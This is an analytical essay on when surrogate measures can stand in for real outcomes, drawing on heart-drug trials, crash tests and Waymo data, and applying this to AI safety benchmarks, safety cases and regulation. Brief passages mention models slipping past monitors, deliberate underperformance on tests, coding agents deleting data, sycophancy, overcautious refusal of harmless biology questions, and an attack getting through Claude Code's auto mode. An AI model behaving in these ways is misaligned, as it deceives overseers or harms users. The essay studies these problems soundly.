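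### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for deciding whether a surrogate can replace the real outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, applies them as four conditions:

- The treatment improves the real outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
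- The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
- Once the analysis adjusts for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. As a formula, it is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

This means two patients with the same blood pressure should have the same risk of a stroke, whether or not they took the drug. In the invented figures below, drug A meets the condition and drug B doesn't.

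| Per 1,000 patients | Placebo | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach low blood pressure | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Strokes among those with low pressure | 20 (5%) | 40 (5%) | 64 (8%) |
| Strokes among those with high pressure | 60 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 26 (13%) |
| All strokes | 80 | 60 | 90 |

People with low blood pressure have fewer strokes in every column, so someone who looked only at that correlation would approve both drugs. But drug B has a side effect that adds three percentage points to every user's stroke risk, so its users have more strokes than people on the placebo. Fleming and DeMets argued in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that a measure can correlate with an outcome without being a valid substitute for it.

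A single trial can rarely confirm the last condition. It may find no remaining effect only because it has too few patients to detect one, which *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* identifies as a main difficulty. A factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome, such as general frailty, can also distort the adjustment. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important "but of limited usefulness in practice".

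Marc Buyse and colleagues therefore compared trials rather than patients. For each trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. They plot the two effects against each other, fit a line, and measure how well the first predicts the second. Four invented trials show the arithmetic.

| Trial | Fall in blood pressure (mmHg) | Fall in strokes | Fall predicted by the line |
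|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 6 | 30% | 24% |
| 4 | 8 | 30% | 32% |

The squared gaps between the actual and predicted falls add up to 80. The squared gaps between the actual falls and their average, 20 percent, add up to 400. The trial-level R-squared is 1 − 80/400, or 0.8, so the effect on blood pressure accounts for 80 percent of the variation in the effect on strokes. With a value near 1, researchers could forecast a new drug's benefit from its effect on blood pressure, provided the new drug works like the old ones. Real analyses need many more than four trials and also allow for the random error in each trial's results.

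How well cholesterol worked as a surrogate for deaths depended on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets describe a combined analysis of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by 10 percent on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total deaths rose by 1 percent. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent.

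According to *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts "validated" surrogates for ordinary approval and weaker, "reasonably likely" ones for accelerated approval. Some later trials of drugs approved on incompletely validated surrogates failed to confirm a survival benefit or contradicted it.

### The heart drugs that raised deaths

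The best-known failure of a surrogate measure involves premature heartbeats. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with these beats had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats, and the FDA approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms. Eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year took them, although no trial had tested whether they saved lives.

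The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats prevent deaths in people who have survived a heart attack and have few or no symptoms from those beats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 patients took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo, for an average of ten months. By the final count, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5 percent). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were also higher on the drugs, at 43 compared with 16 on the placebo. Later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

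The fourfold difference in risk came from comparing patients who had many premature beats with patients who had few. The two groups probably also differed in how badly their hearts were damaged. If the damage caused both the extra beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats would not prevent the deaths. That would explain why the drugs didn't help. But the drugs also killed people, so they must have done harm in some other way. Fleming and DeMets consider such unintended effects the most important reason that surrogates fail, though they say they can only speculate about the cause in any particular case.

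The trial's doctors first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's premature beats, and only then assigned the patient at random to the drug or the placebo. Patients who received the drug died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo, even though the drug had already improved the surrogate in those same patients.

Outcome trials have limits too. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the result too widely, to people with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

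### Crash tests and deaths on the road

Crash tests have a much better record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its side test, a barrier shaped like the front of a large vehicle strikes the driver's side, and instruments in dummies record the forces on the head, torso and pelvis.

*IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) compared these ratings with ten years of American crash records. The study divided the number of drivers killed in left-side crashes by the number involved, then adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Heavier cars protect their occupants better, so without the weight adjustment, a good rating could look protective merely because heavier cars had earned better ratings. The study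 also included only cars with head and torso side airbags as standard equipment, so differences in ratings didn't just reflect which cars had them.

Two other studies made similar adjustments. IIHS's *test performance predicts outcomes in real world crashes* looked at frontal crashes between two cars. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) examined a newer test in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier.

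| Test | Good | Acceptable | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal, crashes between two cars | 74% | 45% | 45% |
| Side | 70% | 64% | 49% |
| Small-overlap frontal | 12% | 11% | 5% (not significant) |

(Each figure is the reduction in a driver's risk of death compared with a poor-rated car.)

The 74 percent figure may overstate the protection because it compares drivers with those in the poor-rated cars they hit. A car that did more damage to the other vehicle would also look safer for its own driver.

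The small-overlap result is weaker, probably for two reasons. Almost every new car already had a good rating on the older frontal test when IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, so the largest improvements had already happened. The study also counted deaths in all frontal crashes, while the test represents only one kind, so even a valid test could show a small effect. If small-overlap crashes accounted for a quarter of frontal deaths and a good design prevented half of those, total frontal deaths would fall by only 12.5 percent.

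None of these studies assigned cars to drivers at random, so careful drivers may have chosen good-rated cars. Adjusting for age and sex wouldn't fully remove that difference. Teoh and Lund partly addressed this by counting deaths per registered vehicle as well as per crash, and got similar results. The case for crash tests is also stronger than the case for the heart drugs because the forces a dummy records are close to the direct cause of injury.

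Crash tests can also be informative when most cars pass them. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that on most measurements at least 75 percent of vehicles fell within the range for a good rating, yet the measurements were still associated with drivers' risk of death. An AI safety benchmark that records only pass or fail can't distinguish between most models once nearly all of them pass.

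### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are AI systems, and researchers can directly count the injuries in their crashes. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

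In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison using about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have had to report even trivial bumps that people would never report, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

| Crashes per million miles | Driverless Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
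|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury (IIHS) | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| All crashes people might report (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The two analyses count injuries differently but agree closely on the reduction. They aren't fully independent, though, since both use Waymo's mileage figures and the crash reports that companies file with the government. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

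Insurance claims provide a partly independent check. Waymo cites a study led by the insurer Swiss Re, which found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25 million miles. The reduction was 90 percent compared with people driving recent car models, which are safer than older ones.

Some of the benefit comes from having fewer people at risk rather than from better driving. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in their comparison involved an empty car. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed, a count that doesn't depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't establish that the cars are as safe as a careful driver.

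It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies driverless-car safety, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need a billion miles to settle the question. The IIHS data support this. Human drivers had about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles on comparable roads, so Waymo's mileage to June would produce about six at the human rate, and a total of two or three could be luck. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to report on deaths separately. Koopman also notes that most of the miles come from places with good driving conditions, so they provide little evidence of how the cars would perform in snowstorms.

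There is also a dispute over which human drivers Waymo's cars should be compared with. A report by Impact NYC claimed that the cars have more crashes involving serious injury or death than New York's for-hire drivers. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, calls the claim wrong. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, and says no public data give both crashes and mileage for ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Waymo's figures imply only about three serious crashes in total, which is enough to show a large gap from the general human rate but too few to compare cities or software versions.

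### What made these checks possible

Researchers could count the outcomes in each of these cases because death certificates, police reports and insurance claims already recorded them. Most harms from language models leave no comparable record of the model's role.

Researchers in both fields also knew the exposure, such as how many patients took a drug or how far a car travelled. Of the driverless crashes in the IIHS data that people might have reported, 41 involved Waymo's former rival Cruise and 64 involved Waymo. Cruise didn't publish adequate mileage figures, so nobody can tell from those counts which company's cars were safer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that adjust for exposure above incident reports for this reason.

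Researchers have used trials of many similar drugs and records for many car models to see whether larger gains on the test went with larger gains in the outcome. There are many language models too, but companies often change a model, its filters and the product around it at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one change.

A drug or a car design also usually stays the same for years. OpenAI, by contrast, began withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o after four days, too soon for most consequences to appear in any record. Waymo also changes its software, so it pools data from all its versions. The pooled result describes the average of past versions, and Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each new one.

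Some harms from AI models come much closer to meeting these conditions than others.

| Harm | Can researchers count it? | Is the exposure known? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents deleting or leaking data | Often, from system logs and customers' reports | Yes, to the company |
| Sexualised images of real people | Yes, where a tool posts them publicly | Partly |
| Suicide and psychosis | Yes, but the chatbot's role is hard to establish | Yes, to the company |
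| Fraud | Losses yes, the model used rarely | No |
| AI-assisted epidemics | No cases so far | No |

Among AI harms, damage by coding agents most closely matches the cases in medicine and car safety. Logs can record what the agent did and how many actions it took, and the loss often follows within minutes. Such damage is also common enough to study without the enormous samples that rare harms require. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions with manual approval and sessions in auto mode is an early example of such a study, though it was not randomised.

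Sexualised images come next, at least where a tool posts them publicly, as Grok did. Suicide and psychosis are harder, despite good medical records. People already in distress may turn to chatbots, so a simple correlation between chatbot use and hospital admissions could mislead in the same way as the one between premature heartbeats and deaths.

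## What evidence would turn a benchmark score into a safety claim?

Drivers of cars rated good in the IIHS side-crash test were 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Nobody can yet translate a 98 percent refusal rate into a similar estimate of real-world harm. To do so, a company would have to make a safety claim, a statement that a system won't cause more than a specified amount of harm in a specified setting. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a claim concerns something a test measures directly or something people have to infer from it, then stating the claim explicitly, and only then gathering evidence.

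### Four claims a company might make

The table shows four claims of increasing strength about an invented chatbot, version 2.1, and fraudulent emails.

| Claim | Exact wording | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused these prompts | "Version 2.1 refused 490 of 500 test prompts asking for phishing emails." | The prompts, settings and answers, with human checks of the judge model | A rerun or human marking that gives a clearly different count |
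| It refuses this kind of request in use | "In the public product, version 2.1 refuses at least 95 percent of requests for phishing emails." | Human review of a random sample of real conversations, repeated after each update | A sample that shows a lower rate, for instance after a new jailbreak spreads |
| It gives people little help towards this harm | "With version 2.1, at most 10 more people in 100 can run a working phishing campaign than with internet search." | An uplift study whose whole 95 percent interval lies below 10 points | An interval entirely above 10 points |
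| Releasing it causes less harm than a stated alternative | "People lose less money to phishing if we release version 2.1 than if we keep version 2.0." | A staged release, with a count of losses that includes fraud committed with other tools | Losses that are no lower where version 2.1 is available |

Adding more prompts to the 500-prompt test would give a more precise refusal rate for similar prompts, but it wouldn't establish the refusal rate in real use, where people may ask differently. *Reality Check* (2025) argues more generally that evaluation methods support broader claims as they include more of the context in which people use AI.

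OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 supports claims at two of these levels. The Thinking model's score on the emotional reliance benchmark fell from 0.812 to 0.785, which supports only a claim about a set of test conversations. The model improved in live traffic, however, which supports a claim about use. Neither result measures whether users became less dependent on ChatGPT, so the card doesn't support a claim about harm.

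A moderately large trial could support the claim about uplift. If 10 percent of people succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 140 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a gain of 10 percentage points. Active Site's laboratory trial was smaller, but its 95 percent interval for the difference still runs only from about −10 to +7 points, because so few people finished the three core tasks. The trial therefore supports a claim that mid-2025 models added no more than about 7 points to a novice's chance of finishing. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people would try, since 7 points would still mean 70 extra successes per 1,000 attempts.

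### Inability and refusal

A low score on a good capability test can support a stronger safety claim than a high refusal score. In the formula for expected harm, an answer contributes nothing unless it is correct and usable. If a model can't produce such answers, the expected harm from its answers is close to zero, no matter how many people ask or how they phrase the request. A high refusal score doesn't limit expected harm in this way, because the model may still be able to produce a usable answer and a new phrasing may get past the refusal. Even a perfect refusal rate in real use wouldn't show that harm fell, because the people refused might all have found equally good help elsewhere.

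The argument from inability holds only if the test covers a skill that the harmful task requires and testers get the model's best performance. A model that deliberately underperforms, or that later gains better tools, could be more capable than its score suggests. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, therefore asks developers to match the skill of likely attackers in drawing out a model's abilities. A low score supports only the claim that this model adds little harm, not that total harm went down.

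For years, companies relied on the argument that a model that failed a biology quiz was unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. They mostly left this argument unstated, according to Lawrence Chan of METR in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. But models soon stopped failing. LAB-Bench, a laboratory benchmark, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview was correcting 75 percent of the errors in the benchmark's laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 percent for human experts with internet access.

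Once models pass expert level, their scores on the test can no longer rule out danger. High scores don't establish danger either. In the Active Site trial, novices using models with expert-level scores did no better at the full set of tasks.

Two kinds of evidence can take the place of a benchmark score. Uplift trials directly test whether people can do more with a model's help than without it. Safeguard tests check whether a capable model can still cause harm while its developer is trying to prevent it. The strictest of these are control evaluations, in which testers assume that the model itself is trying to defeat the safeguards. They devise strategies it might use and check whether it can carry them out. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops such tests, compares them to a bank's precautions against dishonest tellers.

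The argument that safeguards make a model safe is harder to sustain than the argument that the model can't cause harm, because safeguards have to keep working against people who are trying to break them. Around the start of 2025, Chan told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent models slip past monitors more often, which suggests that some of the necessary tools have become less dependable since then.

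### A safety case for a refusal score

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a top claim into sub-claims and lists the evidence, assumptions and doubts for each, so that a critic can find any weak steps. Suppose the company behind version 2.1 makes the top claim that, in the six months after release, the chatbot will lead to no more than 100 phishing frauds that would not otherwise have happened.

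| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users will ask for phishing emails at most 100,000 times | Automated counts from version 2.0's traffic | The new version attracts similar users | Fraudsters may describe the work as marketing |
| The model will refuse at least 98 percent of these requests | It refused 490 of 500 benchmark prompts | Real requests resemble the prompts | Users rephrase, persist and hold long conversations |
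| At most 5 percent of answers will lead to an extra fraud | None from the benchmark | Spam filters and banks stop most attempts | Nobody has measured it |

The arithmetic is correct (100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 100). The argument first fails at the refusal rate, which was measured on test prompts, although the sub-claim is about real use. If the model refused 90 percent of real requests, the chatbot would lead to 500 extra frauds, five times the limit. Even if the 500 prompts were a random sample of real requests, the true failure rate could be as high as 3.6 percent, which would mean 180 frauds. The last sub-claim has even less support, because no refusal benchmark could provide evidence for it.

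The company could repair the middle step by auditing real conversations. Before release, it has no real conversations with the new model to audit, but it could add a safety margin. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a margin for the rest, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry several times its expected load. It is hard to know how large the margin should be.

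### Comparing changes in scores with changes in outcomes

AI researchers could test a benchmark the way medical researchers check surrogates, by comparing effects across many trials. They would collect many changes to safeguards and record how much each one changed both the benchmark score and an observed outcome. Prentice's stricter criteria would require the score to capture a safeguard's whole effect on harm, which is unlikely when safeguards also include banning accounts.

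Comparing the same model with and without a change is better than comparing different models, which differ in their users, abilities and safeguards. A company could give each change to a random half of its users and count the harm in both halves. Data loss caused by coding agents would be a good outcome to measure first. If it happened in one session in 1,000 and a change halved that rate, the company would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to detect the difference, which is practical for a popular product.

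OpenAI and Anthropic have already published five rough comparisons of this kind, though they measure the model's behaviour in use rather than harm to people. The last column divides the share of failures that remained in use by the share the test implied would remain, so a figure of 3 means three times as many remained as the test implied.

| Behaviour | Fall in test | Fall in use | Remaining failures, use ÷ test |
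|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (OpenAI) | 64% | 72% | 0.8 |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies (OpenAI) | 89% | 65% | 3.2 |
| Self-harm and suicide (OpenAI) | 61% | 65% | 0.9 |
| Emotional reliance (OpenAI) | 94% | 80% | 3.3 |
| Dangerous actions by a coding agent (Anthropic) | 87% | 62% | 3.0 |

(The sycophancy figure for use is the midpoint of the results for free and paying users.)

Behaviour improved in use in all five cases, but the size of the improvement on the test barely predicted its size in use (R-squared of about 0.05). Five comparisons are far too few to settle the matter, and none randomly assigned the change to users. Still, they give a rough idea of the margin a company might need, since multiplying the remaining failures by 3.5 would have covered every case.

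No such margin would work against attackers who adapt. Trajectory Labs recorded zero successful attacks on Claude Code's auto mode. Multiplying that result by 3.5 or any other number would still give zero, yet Rehberger soon got an attack through.

A company would need many more comparisons to establish a dependable relation. Even with 20 safeguard changes and an observed R-squared of 0.81, the true value could range from about 0.58 to 0.92. The company would then have to test the relation on models that weren't used to estimate it, by publishing a forecast before each release and comparing it with the outcome.

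A benchmark score could also stop predicting real-world harm once companies start training for it. Ulurmak and Kurban connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer could teach a model to refuse requests worded like the benchmark's without changing how it handles other wordings. Keeping some prompts private would help, as would comparing scores with real-world harm again after each round of training.

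### Trials twice a year

For rare and catastrophic harms, there are no outcomes to compare with benchmark scores. In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti proposes running uplift trials every six months, which would give companies something else to check their benchmarks against.

Suppose a January trial covers four models with benchmark scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70, and finds that they raise novices' success rates by 2, 4, 6 and 8 percentage points. For a model released in April with a score of 75, the trend would predict an uplift of 9 points. If a July trial of that model measured 9 points, the company could keep using the benchmark. If it measured 20, the benchmark would have missed something important, and the company would need to tighten its safeguards and find a better test.

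Righetti notes that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place. That is true if everyone can choose among several models, as in the Active Site trial, but estimating each model's uplift separately requires a separate group for each. With 140 people per group, testing four models against a control group would require 700 participants. The benchmark must also still distinguish between models, because a trial can't calibrate scores that no longer change. The Virology Capabilities Test no longer distinguishes between Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

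The trials might underestimate what people can do with a model. Righetti reports that 40 percent of participants in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Other companies may also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Righetti therefore treats trials as one source of evidence among several, and recommends recording forecasts before the results come in.

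Even if a company can tighten its safeguards after a trial, it will have run a higher risk for a few months. Righetti thinks this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The risk isn't tolerable if the harm in those months could be catastrophic. The plan can't work for open-weight models that have already been released, but a developer that hasn't yet published its weights could first offer the model only through its own servers, run the trial, and then publish them. The EU's code lists delaying the publication of weights as an example of a safety measure.

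### What current rules require

The EU's code comes closest to requiring evidence of validity. It is voluntary, as CSET notes, but gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's text of the code requires full evaluations to have "external validity", which it defines as being calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer may show this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. The requirement therefore covers whether a score predicts behaviour, but not whether that behaviour leads to harm.

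Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be as simple as "moderate", and the code doesn't require them to check it against later events. However, when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". To do this properly, a company would have to keep a record of its past forecasts and how they turned out. The code also requires something very like a safety case, with a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

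Under the code, a developer can avoid independent outside testing for a new model partly by showing that it scores no higher than an accepted older model on capability benchmarks. A high refusal score doesn't qualify a model for this exemption. This distinction follows the argument from inability, but the exemption has the same weakness when tests are saturated. On the Virology Capabilities Test alone, Mythos 5 would look no more capable than its predecessor. The code partly guards against this by also requiring that the developer have no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

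California, New York and Illinois have built their AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe any role that outside evaluators played, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. None of these requirements appears to make developers show that their tests predict real-world harm. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is not enough.

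Incident reports could eventually supply the missing data on outcomes, but mostly to governments. From January 2027, New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's public records law won't apply to these reports, so outside researchers may be unable to compare them with benchmark scores. The law also focuses on disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, so it would capture few of the common harms that researchers could study statistically.

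Guidance from standards bodies is stricter about validity but isn't binding. In a January 2026 draft, NIST asks evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures what they care about or only a proxy for it, and to avoid claims that go beyond the test, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union. It asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures its target directly, is only related to it, or predicts later outcomes. But the guidance doesn't cover refusal tests or uplift studies, so its advice on validity doesn't apply to the scores that companies most often cite as evidence of safety.

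NIST (2026) also describes monitoring after deployment as necessary to confirm that systems work as expected in real conditions, but says validated methods for it are still emerging. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), proposes a way to design assessments of real-world impact. Such documents have some indirect force under California's law, which requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards.

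### The case against waiting for outcomes

A strict requirement for evidence about outcomes might stop useful tests from appearing, because small research groups can build a benchmark but can't track what happens when people use AI in hospitals or banks. For catastrophic risks, that evidence would come only after a catastrophe.

Requiring evidence is much less likely to stall tests if the evidence only has to match the claim. A group that reports how often a model refused 500 prompts needs no data on fraud, and its test can still reveal that an update has damaged the model's refusals. Teoh and Lund could compare IIHS side-crash ratings with deaths only because IIHS was already rating cars. But relying on a measure too early is also risky. Doctors widely prescribed heart drugs that suppressed premature beats before anyone had tested whether the drugs saved lives.

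The objection is much stronger for catastrophes. Suppose that delaying a release costs $50 million and that an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an epidemic by one in 20,000, a change far too small to detect in any record of outcomes. Requiring such a record before anyone took precautions would prevent precautions altogether. The EU's code follows this reasoning by applying the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment.

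But the same arithmetic can justify almost any restriction if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. Restrictions also have drawbacks, such as the strictest models refusing harmless biology questions. Evidence that doesn't measure real-world outcomes can still help here. The Active Site trial, for example, led some forecasters to lower their estimates of the risk of an epidemic.

An alarming score on an unvalidated test can justify adding a temporary precaution, but a reassuring score can't justify removing one. A company can reverse the delay or unnecessary refusals caused by a false alarm, whereas the harm from false reassurance may be permanent. Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since good filters take months to build and early use gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals.
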